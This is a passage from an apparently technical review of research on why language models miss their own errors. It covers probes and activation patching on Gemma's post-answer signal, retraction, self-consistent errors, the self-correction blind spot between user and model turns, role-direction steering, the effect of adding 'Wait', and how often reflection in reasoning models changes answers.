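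### What the hidden state predicts

The token probabilities of the first answer and Gemma's stated confidence were about equally good at predicting whether the answer was right, with AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.74. Token probabilities alone predicted Gemma's verdict with an AUROC of 0.67, and adding stated confidence raised this to 0.83. Among wrong answers, token probabilities predicted the verdict no better than chance (0.48), while stated confidence scored 0.74. So the verdict reflects more than the probabilities that produced the answer, which is good evidence against the first-order account.

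Linear probes on the newline's hidden state at layer 30 of 62 did even better. This table compares their AUROCs with those from combining outward signals such as stated confidence, token probabilities and, in the last two rows, the strength of the Y or N verdict.

| What is predicted | Cases | Outward signals | Post-answer probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's verdict, all answers | 7,223 | 0.908 | 0.986 |
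| Gemma's verdict, wrong answers only | 1,764 | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether Gemma changes a wrong answer | 1,764 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether a changed wrong answer becomes right | 856 | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The newline comes before the request to verify, so the first two scores show that Gemma has more or less settled its verdict before anyone asks for one. However, the scores measure how well the probe predicts *Gemma's own verdict*, which is often mistaken. A probe that predicted every verdict perfectly would approve the same 68% of wrong answers that Gemma does. The probe's output correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict, but at only 0.46 with whether the answer was right.

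The signal contains some doubt that doesn't appear in the verdict. When Gemma had approved a wrong answer, the probe achieved an AUROC of 0.87 in predicting whether Gemma would change the answer anyway, compared with 0.56 for the outward signals.

The score in the last row is much weaker. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the signal encodes whether the model has the knowledge to produce a better answer. The effect is statistically significant but small. As a control, they trained a classifier on only the words and lengths of the questions and answers. It predicted whether second answers were right with an AUROC of 0.585. If that figure applies to the same 856 cases, much of the probe's success could come from the kind of question asked.

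The probe did far better, with scores of 0.81 to 0.86, when GPT-4o supplied the wrong answers for Gemma to check. But Gemma had answered most of those questions correctly itself, and 83% to 89% of its changes succeeded. To predict a successful correction, the probe therefore mostly had to identify the questions Gemma could already answer.

### Sufficient but not necessary

To find out whether Gemma uses the post-answer signal, Kumaran and colleagues ran activation patching on 1,000 questions. They replaced the input for each answer token with an average from other trials, which removed the information about which answer Gemma was judging. Gemma's d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored one hidden state at a time from the clean run.

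| Restored position | Best layer | d′ after restoring | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the answer | 15 | 1.23 | All |
| Newline after the answer | 30 | 0.89 | 74% |
| Last token of the prompt | 35 | 1.25 | All |
| One or nine tokens after the newline | None | About 0.09 | None |

Restoring the newline's hidden state alone recovered most of Gemma's ability to detect errors. The order of the layers also suggests that the information moves from the answer to the newline and then to the end of the prompt, where Gemma outputs its verdict. Probes could decode the verdict just as well from the two positions in the last row, but restoring those positions had no effect, so Gemma apparently doesn't use the information there.

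In the reverse test, however, replacing the newline's hidden state with an average during an otherwise normal run left d′ almost unchanged, so the post-answer signal is sufficient but not necessary. Replacing the last answer token's state in the same way reduced d′ to −0.21 at layer 22, but did no harm by layer 30. Replacing both reduced d′ further than replacing the answer token alone (at layer 27, d′ was 0.31 rather than 0.82). The two positions seem to hold overlapping copies of the evaluation, so Gemma doesn't need the newline's copy as long as the answer token is intact.

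The earlier study of confidence makes it less likely that the patching result arose because the newline merely holds a copy of the answer, which later positions check themselves. Kumaran and colleagues took the newline's hidden state from a question on which Gemma had low confidence and inserted it into one on which it had high confidence. Gemma then reported lower confidence, although the question and answer were unchanged. A hidden state from another high-confidence question had no such effect. If the newline held only the content of an answer, both swaps should have caused similar disruption.

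They also blocked attention between positions. With a short prompt, stopping the final position from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of the confidence ratings, no more than a control did. Stopping it from attending to the newline changed about 21%. So Gemma mostly retrieves an evaluation it has already made rather than working one out when asked. With a longer prompt, blocking attention to the newline made no difference, perhaps because the information also travels through the many tokens in between.

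### Other models and tasks

Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, gave similar results on 3,500 trivia questions. It distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as Gemma, with an almost identical d′ of 1.63, but was more likely to reject an answer. It approved only 50% of its wrong answers and 95% of its right ones. Its accuracy rose from 58.5% to 63.2%. The probe predicted the model's verdicts with an AUROC of 0.961. It predicted whether changes to wrong answers would succeed with an AUROC of 0.679, compared with 0.575 for outward signals. Restoring the newline recovered about 70% of the lost d′, and removing it again had almost no effect.

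Kumaran and colleagues also tested Gemma on MNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They analysed only the "neutral" cases, because Gemma approved nearly all its answers on the others. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the probe predicted whether the new one would be right with an AUROC of 0.862, while outward signals did no better than chance. The probe's AUROC is much higher than on trivia, but MNLI has only three possible answers, so a model that rejects one has two left.

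A probe trained on MNLI verdicts also predicted trivia verdicts well (0.934), but one trained on trivia did poorly on MNLI (0.587). Probes for whether a change would succeed didn't transfer from either task to the other. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) had similarly found in *Language Models Know More Than They Show* that a probe for truthfulness carries over only to tasks that need similar skills. The evidence therefore doesn't support a single direction that marks an error as fixable in every task.

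### Correctness or commitment?

A follow-up study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), suggests that the post-answer signal reflects how ready a model is to stand by its answer more than whether the answer is right. Models answered a question, rated their confidence, and later chose between showing the answer to a fictitious user and responding "I don't know". In four models without extended reasoning, on two multiple-choice datasets, stated confidence usually predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness. The typical gap in AUROC was 0.13 for ratings in words and 0.20 for ratings in numbers. Token probabilities predicted the choice and correctness about equally well, and they predicted correctness better than stated confidence did.

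A gap of this kind doesn't prove much by itself, because it would appear even if stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness and the model committed to an answer whenever that estimate was high enough. Confidence would then predict the decision perfectly and correctness only imperfectly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with token probabilities. What remained still predicted the decision, but it predicted correctness barely better than chance. This is fairly strong evidence that stated confidence contains something unrelated to truth, provided that token probabilities capture most of the model's evidence about the answer.

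Gemma's hidden states also represented the model's later decision separately from whether its answer was correct. The hidden state at the newline already carried information about the decision, and the direction for the decision was nearly perpendicular to the direction for correctness. In Gemma 4, a newer version, steering along a direction for stated confidence changed how often the model withheld its answer.

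This would explain why a probe can predict Gemma's verdict almost perfectly while Gemma still approves most of its own wrong answers. The signal predicts Gemma's verdict much better than it predicts whether the answer is correct.

### Taking back an answer without being asked

Models sometimes withdraw an answer right after giving it, without being asked to check it. Yang and Jia (2025) call this retraction. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, they studied it in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They asked questions like "Name a politician who was born in New York City", which often produce wrong answers such as Hillary Clinton. They kept only wrong answers that the model should have been able to reject. For example, they kept Clinton only if the model contradicted its original answer when asked separately where she was born. They then put the wrong answer back in the model's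 turn and let the model continue writing.

The models rarely retracted their wrong answers. On these questions, Llama 3.1 8B retracted 26% of them, Olmo 2 7B 13% and Qwen 2.5 7B 11%. On a second set, which asked for the child of a given person, the rates ranged from 1.5% to 15%. A 70-billion-parameter Llama retracted 53% of its wrong answers on the first set.

To find out why, Yang and Jia trained linear probes on right and wrong answers from three other question sets. They call what these probes measure the model's "internal belief" about an answer. On the new questions, the probes were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones but much better at predicting which answers the model would retract. Measures of uncertainty, such as how much the model's answers varied over repeated attempts, hardly predicted retraction.

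So Llama may have stored Clinton's birthplace, but when it outputs her name, its hidden state usually looks like that of a model giving a right answer. The knowledge needed to detect the error has not affected the signal, so the model is not failing to report an error it has already detected.

Steering confirmed that this signal affects retraction. Yang and Jia derived a steering direction from the right and wrong answers in the other question sets, and added or subtracted it at the last token of the new answer. They also fine-tuned Llama to follow right answers with "is the correct answer" and wrong ones with "is not the correct answer". The rates below are calculated from their results for Llama on the birthplace questions, where half the answers were right. d′ measures how well retraction separates wrong answers from right ones.

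| Condition | Wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 26% | 3% | 1.3 |
| Steered towards disbelief | 93% | 87% | 0.3 |
| Steered towards belief | 1% | 0% | – |
| Fine-tuned | 85% | 24% | 1.7 |

Steering towards disbelief made Llama retract nearly every answer and made it much worse at choosing which ones to retract. Fine-tuning also increased retractions, but it improved that choice. After fine-tuning, the original probes matched the facts better, which suggests that the training had made the internal signal more accurate. But the models had produced few right answers, so Yang and Jia added some from the answer key, and the fine-tuned model may partly have learned to recognise answers that it wouldn't have given.

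Steering towards disbelief works partly by making the model keep writing. Without steering, Llama ended its response straight after the answer in 74% of the birthplace cases. Steering cut this to almost zero, and the model often went on to mention the person's birthplace or profession, which could expose the mistake. Adding the word "is" after the answer, so that Llama had to continue, raised its retraction rate for wrong answers from 26% to 57%, and 83% of its retractions were still justified. This method is much more selective than steering and needs no access to hidden states.

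Steering also worked to some extent on arithmetic. Yang and Jia found 188 GSM8K problems that Llama got wrong, and steered the model near the first wrong token in each solution. The final answer was then right in 37.8% of cases when they steered towards disbelief and 17.6% when they steered towards belief, so nearly half the benefit may have come from disturbing the model at that point, regardless of direction.

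### Errors that a model makes every time

Some errors give no internal sign that they are wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model gives the same wrong answer under greedy decoding and in 15 further random samples. Among Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a greater share of all errors in larger models.

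Standard methods of error detection all did worse on them. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether the answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Disagreement among several samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.92 | 0.79 |
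| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Comparing samples can't reveal an error when they all give the same wrong answer. The probe still works to a degree, but it is much less accurate. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a class of false answers whose hidden states largely overlap with those of true ones. The paper argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, even if it learned it wrongly.

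For the last row of the table, Tan and colleagues gave the question and the first model's answer to a second model, trained a probe on that model's hidden states and combined the two scores. This helped for all four models they tested, on science and trivia questions. Different models seldom share these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B made a self-consistent error.

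Much of the improvement seems to come from the second model's additional knowledge. When Qwen 2.5 72B checked the answers of a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, the best combination gave no weight to the smaller model's hidden states. Llama 3.2 3B, which is smaller than the model it was checking, raised the AUROC only from 0.825 to 0.845. A second model's hidden states are external feedback, so using them works around the limits of intrinsic self-correction but isn't an example of it.

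Probes can also succeed without detecting anything specific to the model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using hidden states from the question alone. Probes on another model's hidden states generally did about as well as probes on the model's own, apparently because models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions (about 80% of the time for factual ones). A probe can therefore do well just by detecting which questions are hard. On questions where the two models differed, probes on the model's own hidden states did modestly better for facts but no better for mathematics. A model's hidden states do seem to contain some information about its own factual knowledge that another model's lack, but less than the usual probe scores suggest.

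### Why the signal does so little

Making Gemma less cautious about rejecting answers looks like an obvious way to improve it. Models seem to apply a threshold to their confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models the option of declining to answer multiple-choice questions. The models' confidence, measured beforehand, was a far better predictor of when they would decline than the question's difficulty or subject. Steering Gemma towards higher confidence made it decline less often, and steering it towards lower confidence had the opposite effect. When the prompt specified a threshold, the models adjusted to it. A signal that an answer is wrong might therefore be present but have no effect because it falls short of the threshold.

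However, a threshold that made Gemma less inclined to approve its answers might not raise its accuracy much. With a d′ of 1.67, a version of Gemma that caught half of its trivia errors would also reject about 5% of its right answers, compared with under 2% now. A version that caught 80% would reject about 20% of its right answers, and since three-quarters of its answers are right, nearly half of all its rejections would be mistaken. Only about a third of Gemma's changes to wrong answers succeed, so flagging an extra error gains at most a third of a right answer on average, while abandoning a right answer usually loses a whole one.

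The more serious limits are the quality of the signal and the knowledge available to replace a wrong answer. Gemma's post-answer signal seems to make too little use of its token probabilities. These predicted correctness slightly better than its stated confidence did, but their correlation with the probe's reading of the signal was only 0.21. Gemma would evaluate its answers better if the signal depended more on these probabilities. The experiments don't explain why it depends on them so little, or which attention heads and other components compute the evaluation.

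They also do not explain why a model, at the moment it answers, fails to use knowledge in its judgement that it can state in a separate conversation. The success of fine-tuning in Llama suggests that training can help a model use some of that knowledge. The effect of adding the word "is" suggests that some of it becomes available once the model writes a little more.

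## Why models miss their own errors but catch the same errors from a user

In the retraction experiments, Llama often kept a wrong name that it would contradict when asked about the person separately. But the separate question was worded differently, so those experiments don't show how much depends on who gave the answer. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) made a closer comparison by putting the same wrong solution either in the user's message or in the model's own turn. Models corrected the error far less often when it was in their own turn. Tsui has since run experiments on the cause.

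### One error in two positions

A chat model receives a conversation as a single text, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. A researcher can write any words at the start of the model's turn and let the model continue from there. The model computes its hidden states from the text alone, so it has no separate record of whether it wrote those words.

Tsui used this to create two conditions. With an external error, the user's message contains a question and a wrong solution, and the model writes a reply. With an internal error, the user's message contains only the question, and the wrong solution forms the start of the model's unfinished turn. The user doesn't ask for a check in either case. The table gives average correction rates for 14 open models that did not reason at length before answering, including four Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched off.

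| Dataset | Cases | Contents | Corrected in the user's message | Corrected in the model's own turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 286 | Trivial questions with a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3 | 91.0% | 49.9% |
| GSM8K-SC | 1,313 | School word problems with one planted mistake | 88.1% | 18.3% |
| PRM800K-SC | 448 | Harder mathematics with more realistic mistakes | 62.0% | 20.0% |

For GSM8K-SC, a language model rewrote correct solutions to include an error in one step that led to a wrong answer. The error was a misreading of the problem, a bad plan or a slip. One problem in PRM800K-SC is to count the ways a committee of five Democrats, five Republicans and one independent can sit around a table with each party together. The solution uses 60 orderings for each group of five instead of 120, which gives 7,200 seatings instead of 28,800.

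The self-correction blind spot is the proportional drop in correction when the error moves from the user's message to the model's own turn:

$$\text{blind spot} = \frac{E - I}{E}$$

Here $E$ is the share of external errors that the model corrects and $I$ is the share of internal ones. On GSM8K-SC, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 97.4% of external errors and 65.5% of internal ones, so its blind spot was (97.4 − 65.5) / 97.4, or about 33%. The 14 open models had an average blind spot of 64.5%. Sampling at temperature 0.6 instead of 0 gave broadly similar results.

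The gap also appears outside mathematics. In a task that requires tracking objects as people swap them, Qwen3-14B (with its reasoning mode off) corrected 99.6% of external errors but 9.6% of internal ones.

### What the 64.5% measures

Planting the same error in a user's message and in the model's own turn helps to separate missing knowledge from unused knowledge. If the model corrects the error only in the user's message, it had the knowledge but didn't use it in its own turn. If it misses the error in both places, the test doesn't show whether it lacked the knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B had a blind spot of 88.9% on PRM800K-SC, but it corrected only 18.1% of the errors when they came from the user, so missing knowledge may explain most of its failures on that dataset.

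The 64.5% is therefore a relative drop, measured on mistakes that the model might never make, and not the share of its own mistakes that a model misses in ordinary use. Llama's blind spot of 88.9% reflects a fall of 16 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4's smaller blind spot of 57.2% reflects a fall of 57 points on SCLI5.

Tsui also took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the test. These results are much weaker evidence of unused knowledge than the planted errors give, and the samples were small (76 to 274 mistakes each). Low rates are expected, since models tend to make mistakes on questions they find hard. Tsui treats the figures as a lower bound on the mistakes that a model had the knowledge to catch. However, some of the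 corrections might have come from a lucky second attempt, which a control where the model simply answered the question again would reveal.

The benchmark is also limited because it contains only wrong solutions. It measures how often models repair wrong answers, but not how often they overturn correct ones. A model that rejected every solution and started again would do well on this test, but could lose accuracy in ordinary use.

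The two conditions also differ in the error's position. The model has to begin a new reply after an error in the user's turn, but after an error in its own turn it continues a text that may already end in a final answer, so it can stop there, as Llama usually did in Yang and Jia's experiments. This may explain some of the stranger results, such as Qwen3-14B correcting only 0.4% of the trivial errors in SCLI5 when they were in its own turn. Tsui acknowledges that role and position change together, and limits the claim to conversational role (whose turn the text is in) rather than authorship.

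### Relabelling a claim without changing it

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested the effect of the label more directly. They planted a false intermediate claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's written thoughts and kept the cases where the model continued without correcting it. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning, in some conditions after adding an exact copy of the claim presented as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory.

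In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these labels significantly increased how often the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong, by 23 to 93 percentage points. On arithmetic, Llama 3.3 70B flagged none of the claims that appeared only in its own thoughts, 60.0% of those repeated in a user's message, and 86.7% of those repeated as a memory.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the extra copy worked just by drawing attention to the claim. When they put the second copy inside the model's thoughts instead, Qwen 2.5 72B's flagging rate rose only from 16.7% to 23.3%, compared with 70.0% for the memory label. Telling the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate to 3.3%.

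But role alone doesn't explain the result. Qwen flagged 30.0% of the claims when the copy was in a system message with a meaningless tag in place of "memory", about the same as when it was in plain brackets with no role label (33.3%). Much of the benefit came from the word "memory", and some of it from setting the claim apart from the surrounding text. Chen and colleagues conclude that models need a claim to be "addressable", a separate object that they can name and reject. This explanation fits their data better than a simple preference for checking other speakers.

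Flagging more errors did not significantly improve the final answers. Without any relabelling, Llama never flagged the error but still reached the right answer in 70.0% of the arithmetic cases. It reached the right answer in 80.0% of cases with the user label and 56.7% with the memory label. Each setting had only 30 cases, so the experiment could have missed moderate effects in either direction. Llama often ignored the false claim and worked out the answer again without comment. In *Self-Correction Bench*, however, models usually failed to reach the right answer, so silent recalculation can't account for that gap.

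### The conversational-role direction

To look for the cause inside the models, Tsui compared the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B at the last token of the planted error. The text of the error is the same in both conditions, so subtracting one hidden state from the other removes much of what the model represents about its content. Averaging the differences over $N$ cases gives the conversational-role direction:

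$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{\text{internal}} - h_i^{\text{external}}\right)$$

This direction points from the hidden states for a user's error towards those for the model's own error. From the middle layers onwards, directions calculated from different datasets were more similar than chance would predict, which suggests that they capture more than the content of one set of problems.

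Tsui then steered the models by subtracting a multiple of $d$ from the hidden state at the last token of an internal error. This shifts the hidden state towards the one the model would have had if the user had made the error, without changing the prompt. Tsui intervened only at layer 13, chosen after trying different settings. The controls were a random direction of the same length and the reverse of the conversational-role direction. The steering direction always came from GSM8K-SC, so the other two datasets test whether it transfers. The table shows the share of errors corrected, with the steering strength in brackets.

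| Model and dataset | No steering | Role direction (3) | Random (3) | Reversed (3) | Role direction (5) | Error in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K-SC | 1.9% | 25.8% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 31.4% | 65.2% |
| Llama, SCLI5 | 13.6% | 48.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.3% | 79.7% |
| Llama, PRM800K-SC | 2.0% | 13.4% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 12.3% | 18.1% |
| Qwen, GSM8K-SC | 19.0% | 31.4% | 19.1% | 16.3% | 60.8% | 89.5% |
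| Qwen, SCLI5 | 55.9% | 63.3% | 59.8% | 64.3% | 66.4% | 68.2% |
| Qwen, PRM800K-SC | 14.1% | 20.5% | 14.5% | 10.0% | 26.6% | 57.6% |

At strength 3, the role direction outperformed the random one by a statistically significant margin in five of the six rows. The exception was Qwen on SCLI5, where the blind spot was already only 18% without steering. This is good evidence that the direction influences whether these two models correct themselves, and that this effect extends to other mathematical problems.

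Tsui writes that the direction "gates" self-correction, which seems too strong. At strength 3, steering closed about 38% of the gap between internal and external errors for Llama on GSM8K-SC and about 18% for Qwen. The rest of the gap may involve other layers or positions, or differences that a single direction can't capture. A further test would be to add the direction while the model reads a user's error. If the model then stopped correcting users, the case for a gate would be stronger.

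Steering can also be too strong. On SCLI5, steering Llama along the role direction raised its correction rate from 13.6% to 48.6% at strength 3, a gain of 35 points, but only to 27.3% at strength 5. At strength 5, Llama occasionally wrote the marker that opens a new model turn before correcting the error, as if its own text had become a message from someone else. Steering along the random direction cut the rate to zero, so comparing the two directions exaggerates the benefit of the role direction.

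Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar direction in models that play the part of a user. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, they contrasted how a model represents the user's and the assistant's perspectives on the same dialogue. Steering along this direction made the model behave more like a user, but could exaggerate that behaviour and override the individual user's profile. This supports the idea that models represent conversational roles in a form that affects their behaviour, although the study did not concern error correction.

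### Why adding "Wait" works

Adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own turn was much simpler and had a larger effect. When Tsui did this, the blind spot of the 14 models shrank by 89.3% on average, and they corrected 95.7% of errors on SCLI5, 79.6% on GSM8K-SC and 50.4% on PRM800K-SC. "But" and "However" helped less, each raising the correction rate on GSM8K-SC to about 60%.

One might expect "Wait" to make the model treat its own text as someone else's. To test this, Tsui measured how far the word moved the hidden state along the conversational-role direction. If $\Delta h$ is the change that "Wait" produces, the equivalent steering strength is

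$$\alpha = \frac{\Delta h \cdot d}{d \cdot d}$$

If a hidden state had only two numbers, the role direction $d$ were (2, 0), and "Wait" changed the state by (−0.2, 3), the equivalent strength would be −0.4 / 4 = −0.1. The change is large, but nearly all of it is at right angles to the role direction. The measured averages at layer 13 were −0.09 for Llama and −0.01 for Qwen. Steering needed strengths of −2 or −3 to have much effect, so "Wait" apparently works through a different mechanism. The measurement covers only one layer and does not identify that mechanism.

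Tsui suggests that models learn to associate words like "Wait" with reconsideration during pre-training, when they learn to predict ordinary text. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) supports this with tests of partly trained versions of OLMo-2, an open model, before any training in the roles of user and assistant. These versions could already correct some planted errors, and did so more often when "Wait," followed the error.

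On mathematics, accuracy with "Wait," closely matched a mixture of two other conditions:

$$A_{\text{Wait}} = e\,A_{\text{told}} + (1-e)\,A_{\text{silent}}$$

Here $e$ is how often the model explicitly acknowledges an error after "Wait,". $A_{\text{told}}$ is its accuracy when the added text is "Wait, I made a mistake", and $A_{\text{silent}}$ is how often it reaches the right answer without acknowledging an error when nothing is added after the faulty solution. If $e$ is 40%, $A_{\text{told}}$ is 60% and $A_{\text{silent}}$ is 20%, the predicted accuracy is 36%. Adding "Wait," seems to help by making the model more likely to acknowledge an error, and once it has done so, it is about as accurate as when the added text states the mistake.

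This also shows why adding "Wait" could do harm. In both studies, the researchers added it to solutions they knew were wrong. After a right answer, the same word might lead a model to look for an error that isn't there, as the request to "find problems" did. A fair test would add "Wait" to both right and wrong answers and report the results for each separately.

### Correction words in the training data

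Models that can correct themselves still need a prompt to do it. Tsui blames the examples used to turn a pre-trained model into an assistant. These mostly show polished answers, so the model rarely sees an assistant make a mistake and then fix it.

In several widely used collections of ordinary assistant answers, the median example contained no correction words such as "Wait", "But", "However", "No" and "Hmm". In two collections of answers written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. On GSM8K-SC, models used 179.5% more correction words after errors from a user than after their own errors.

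The counts only roughly measure how often text contains real corrections. Reasoning models write much longer answers, which gives these words more chances to appear, and "But" and "However" have many other uses. Even "Wait" does not always signal an error. *Oops, Wait* (2026), a study of such words in reasoning models, found that models also write it after reaching the solution, when they are double-checking or restating the result.

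Fine-tuning gives stronger evidence. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections, and its average blind spot fell by 76.0%. More than 98% of the examples came from non-mathematical sources, yet the model improved on all three mathematical datasets, so it probably did not just learn more mathematics.

| Dataset | External errors corrected, before → after | Internal errors corrected, before → after | Blind spot, before → after |
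|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 79.7% → 67.8% | 13.6% → 61.9% | 82.9% → 8.8% |
| GSM8K-SC | 65.2% → 55.6% | 1.9% → 36.3% | 97.1% → 34.7% |
| PRM800K-SC | 18.1% → 29.5% | 2.0% → 23.2% | 88.9% → 21.2% |

The model became much better at correcting its own errors, but the blind spot also shrank on the first two datasets because the model became worse at correcting the user's errors. If it had still corrected 65.2% of the user's errors on GSM8K-SC, the blind spot would have been about 44% instead of 34.7%.

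The experiment shows that such training can reduce the blind spot, but not that a lack of it was the original cause. The examples also taught the model to reason step by step and to eliminate wrong options, and either habit could help. Qwen3 also shows that a model can learn to correct itself in one mode and still fail to in another. Its training covered both a reasoning mode and an ordinary mode, but the blind spot remained in the ordinary mode. In that mode, Qwen3-32B corrected an average of 4.5% of internal errors, or 79.3% when "Wait" followed the error, compared with 89.4% in reasoning mode. Reasoning models in general had little or no blind spot.

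### Too reluctant and too ready to change

The same model can miss its own errors and also abandon right answers when a user asks "Are you sure?", though the two behaviors seem to conflict. Llama 3.1 8B failed to correct 98.1% of the errors planted in its own turn on GSM8K-SC, and it overturned 58.8% of its right answers on BoolQ when asked to recheck.

In the first test, the model is partway through its own turn, and nothing suggests that the text so far is wrong. In the second, it has finished its turn and has to respond to a new message that expresses doubt. The first test measures how often the model keeps a wrong answer, and the second measures how often it abandons a right one, so a model can easily fail both.

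In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found both tendencies in one experiment. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. In a second message, they told it that it could change its answer, and in some conditions they also reported the choice and accuracy of another model, which was fictitious. They either left Gemma's first answer visible or replaced it with "xx".

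Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. With the answer visible and no advice, Gemma never changed it. This preference for its own answer disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model, with change rates of 33.2% when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. *Self-Correction Bench* also found that the same text had a different effect depending on who appeared to have written it.

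But Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. Suppose it is 80% confident in its answer, and a model with 70% accuracy chooses the other one. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

That is a fall of 17 points, and Gemma should still keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, however, opposing advice lowered its confidence on average 2.6 times as much as it should have. In this example, a fall of that size would take its confidence to about 37%, and Gemma would switch. Agreeing advice had almost exactly the effect that Bayes' rule prescribes. Gemma switched less often when it could see its first answer, but opposing advice still made it switch 39.2% of the time, compared with 85.0% when the answer was hidden.

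A model can reject an answer in its own earlier turn. In a simpler task from the same study, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, then replaced its answer with the wrong one. When the next message invited it to reconsider, Gemma changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, averaged over supporting, opposing and absent advice. It changed its real answers only 8.8% of the time. The planted error was in a finished turn and a new message invited Gemma to reconsider it, which may matter as much as whose error it was. An experiment could measure how much each factor contributes by placing the same right and wrong answers in an unfinished turn, a finished turn and a user's message, with and without an expression of doubt.

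## What reflection does inside reasoning models

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in *Self-Correction Bench*, and they often write "Wait" on their own. A reasoning model first writes a long chain of thought between two special markers, then gives a final answer, usually with a short worked solution. Developers train the leading reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems with known answers, a program checks its final answers, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind of text that led to correct ones. Smaller models often learn by imitating a larger model's chains of thought, which is called distillation.

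The program that grades answers during training checks only the final answer, so nobody directly teaches the model to recheck its work. Rechecking presumably becomes a habit because it sometimes corrects a wrong solution. But a model that finds the right answer and goes over it three more times earns the same reward as one that stops there, so much of the rechecking could be useless.

### How often rechecking changes the answer

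In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what reflection does by collecting 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics datasets. The datasets ranged in difficulty from MATH500, on which the best models score over 95%, to two years of the AIME, a competition for strong American school students.

A chain of thought often states an answer several times. To find these answers, Kang and colleagues had a language model read each question and the numbered lines of its chain of thought, and list every line that contained a candidate answer. The model only had to recognise the quantity the question asked for, not solve the problem. People checked 426 of the extracted candidates and accepted 94%.

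Kang and colleagues call the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection. A reflection is confirming if the answer stays the same, and corrective if a wrong answer becomes right. It can also make a right answer wrong or replace one wrong answer with another. Over 90% of reflections were confirming, and for most models fewer than 2% were corrective. Everything after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

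The share of reflections that correct a wrong answer understates what reflection achieves, because most of the answers a model rechecks are already right. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right at the first try, then rechecks each answer four times, for a total of 400 reflections. If it corrects 4 of the 20 wrong answers, only 1% of its reflections are corrective, even though it has fixed 20% of its errors.

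Another of their experiments gives a rough idea of the real repair rate. They trained a small model to detect candidate answers as Qwen3-8B wrote, and ended the chain of thought at the first one. The share of errors removed, calculated from their accuracy figures, is a net figure (repaired answers minus overturned ones).

| Dataset | Stopped at first answer | Full reasoning | Errors removed by continuing | Tokens saved by stopping |
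|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 94.4% | 97.4% | 54% | 2,843 (49%) |
| AMC | 90.0% | 93.0% | 30% | 4,847 (37%) |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 82.1% | 19% | 5,445 (29%) |
| Olympiad Bench | 76.9% | 80.2% | 14% | 4,154 (28%) |
| AIME 2025 | 65.0% | 70.8% | 17% | 5,334 (23%) |

On average, continuing past the first answer removed about a fifth of the errors and made the output about 43% longer. The true share is probably a little lower. In the direct count, the gain was at most 3.5 points for any model, compared with an average of 3.8 here, so the detector may sometimes have stopped Qwen before it had reached an answer.

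Kang and colleagues also tried to predict which problems needed more reflection. They gave another small model only the question, and Qwen continued to its third candidate answer if that model predicted a correction. This reduced token use by 24.5% and accuracy by 2.9 points, compared with 29.9% and 3.8 points when Qwen always stopped at the first answer.

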